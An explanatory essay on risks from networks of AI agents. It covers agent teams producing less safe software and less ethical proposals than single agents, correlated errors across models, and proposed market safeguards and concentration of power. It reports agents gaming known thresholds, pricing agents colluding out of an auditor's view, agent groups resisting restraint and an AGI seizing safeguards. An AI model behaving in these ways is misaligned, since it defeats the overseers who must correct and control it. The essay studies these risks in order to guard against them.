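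Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis test. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours seem to explain most of the difference, though the researchers observed them without controlling them. In the news test, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that could have been chance. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis result, but something else must have caused most of the gap on news.

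The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| One programmer leads on safety | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
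| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

The safety lead could change any file in the project, whichever agent had written it. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help. Neither did having the agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

In a third test, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as getting around sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, though the gap was smaller for most of the other models. Adding an independent ethics lead made the Opus 4.1 teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

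A higher safety score does not always mean a better program. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but would cost four times the budget and give 72 people treatment they didn't need. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's balance between the two goals as their standard, which is reasonable but not obviously right.

All the models were also Anthropic's, and each team consisted of copies of one model working for one owner, so the experiments tested divided work but not divided ownership. The best remedy would be harder to apply across organisations, because a hospital can't appoint a safety lead with the power to rewrite an insurer's software. A written specification would be easier to share, and Paliskara and colleagues found that separate agents also did better when they all had the same list of priorities.

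### Different products, the same mistakes

Products built on one base model can inherit its faults. If the base model confuses two drugs with similar names, a prescription checker, a pharmacy chatbot and a program that writes discharge letters may all confuse them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares this to investing. Owning shares in many companies protects an investor from bad news at one of them but not from a crash that hits them all. Similarly, adding agents doesn't reduce the risk from a fault they all share.

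Attackers can exploit shared faults too. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the small model may inherit the large one's weaknesses. An attack that works on one product could then work on many others.

Rival suppliers may also depend on the same hardware. Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and it apologised to the companies that use the centre. Anthropic, which develops Claude, rents computing power from SpaceX, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*. But Anthropic cited only an infrastructure issue, while OpenAI cited a routing error for ChatGPT's outage, according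 to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Nobody has established a common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Whatever the cause, a business that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup could have lost both.

Models from different companies also tend to get the same questions wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct. This formula estimates how many independent opinions the models provided:

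n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured r at 0.391 for nine models, so n, the equivalent number of independent models, is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even a thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

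A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

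Mathematics has clearer answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 problems, and every model failed the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote or router that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8%. But 17 problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

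Changing supplier may add very little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when leading models judged which of two answers was better, the average correlation between their errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open models was only 0.07.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Similar training data and methods probably explain part of this overlap. It was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Rival systems might therefore become worse at catching each other's mistakes as they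 improve.

The overlap in errors varies a lot between tests. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of unexpected agreement depends heavily on which models researchers include and how much agreement they expect. Some agreement is normal even between independent models, just as two good students will both miss the hardest exam questions without copying from each other.

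Using more than one model still helps catch errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Anyone who wants one model to check another should test whether they fail on different cases, because models from different companies don't reliably do so. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared just as many errors as one from the same family. Pairing a model that tended to avoid firm verdicts with one that gave them more readily worked better.

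Shared judgements can also shut people out. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If each employer ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been poorly qualified, so not all of these rejections were necessarily mistakes, but a good applicant whom all the models underrate would have nowhere else to apply.

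### Rules for networks of agents

Competition can make these problems worse by rewarding developers who cut corners on safety. Suppose safety checks raise the cost of an agent's work from $10 to $12 per job. If customers can't tell which agents were checked, most will choose the $10 agent, and the careful developer will lose business.

Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates, so that customers can recognise a careful agent and pay more for it. This should help when a mistake would harm the customer. When it would harm other people, the customer may still prefer the cheaper agent, so Tomašev and colleagues also want to charge agents for harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a higher fee, because it would make the database slower and less accurate for everyone.

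Their other market rules are meant to contain accidents. Agents would work in a controlled environment with limited access to the internet, banks and critical infrastructure. If activity surged dangerously, the system would automatically slow down or pause, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Before joining, each agent would have to show that it could resist manipulation and that people could shut it down.

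A reputation system would record how each agent had behaved. Every agent would need a permanent identity linked to its legal owner, so that the owner of a banned agent couldn't relaunch it under another name. For risky work, an agent would also put down a deposit and lose it if caught misbehaving. If an agent could gain $100 by cheating and had a one in five chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $500 to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance were one in 50, the deposit would have to exceed $5,000, which could keep out small, honest firms. Deposits are only practical if the auditing is good enough to catch most cheating.

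For auditing, Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof records and independent human overseers with the power to intervene. They would keep some warning thresholds secret, because agents might learn to stay just below any threshold they knew. They also propose regulation through legal liability, insurance, limits on monopolies and agreements between countries. An insurer that charged more for risky agents would give developers another reason to be careful.

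Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are still undeveloped, and some have obvious weaknesses. A person can't properly check thousands of requests an hour. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by responding to each other's prices, without sending messages an auditor could find. A completely closed market would be safe but nearly useless, and every connection that makes it useful also gives a dangerous agent a way out.

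They expect several layers of protection to be strong together if the layers fail for different reasons. The evidence on shared errors is a problem for this plan because the plan relies partly on AI systems to check agents' work. A system that makes the same mistakes as the agents would approve their faulty work.

### The number of systems and who controls them

Having many AI systems doesn't guarantee that many organisations control them. The dangers for hospitals would be different in each of these four cases:

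| | One organisation in control | Many organisations in control |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A company runs the same model for every hospital. One fault can affect them all, and the company can cut any of them off. | Each hospital runs its own copy of an open model. One fault can affect them all, but no company can cut them off. |
| Many models | A company runs a different model for each hospital. Fewer faults affect them all, but the company can still cut any of them off. | Hospitals run different models from different suppliers. Fewer faults affect them all, but it is harder to say who is responsible when the systems interact. |

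The risk of a common fault depends on how many truly different systems there are, while the risk of harmful interactions tends to grow with the number of systems that depend on each other. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950, and the agents in any pair might misunderstand each other. A single owner can reduce this risk by putting one agent or person in charge of safety, as the sepsis teams did.

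Whether power becomes entrenched depends on who controls the AI. A company that ran AI for every hospital could raise its prices, favour its own products and use its profits to buy promising rivals. It would also have great influence over regulators, because they could hardly shut it down without closing wards. Dividing the company's model into a thousand specialised ones would not reduce this power if the company still owned them all. Bostrom's singleton is the extreme case, in which no other power is left to correct a bad decision.

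Spreading control makes it harder to respond to an emergency. Anthropic could withdraw its two best models from every customer in June 2026, but nobody could withdraw an open model that thousands of hospitals had downloaded, even if it had a deadly fault. Competing developers may also find it harder to slow down for safety, because each fears that the others will carry on.

Power could still become concentrated in a network with many owners. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one group of agents might outcompete the rest and then use its resources to resist attempts to restrain it. People who can afford the best agents could also pull further ahead of everyone else. Regulators would have to measure how much computing power and influence each owner or group has, because ten thousand small agents could all work for the same company.

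The safeguards could also create a new centre of power. An organisation that can remove any dangerous agent from the market can also remove a competitor's agent or a critic's. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take control of the safeguards, and they don't have a full solution. A partial solution would be to let a regulator suspend an agent for a few days but require a court's approval for a longer suspension. That would make abuse harder without slowing the first response to an emergency.
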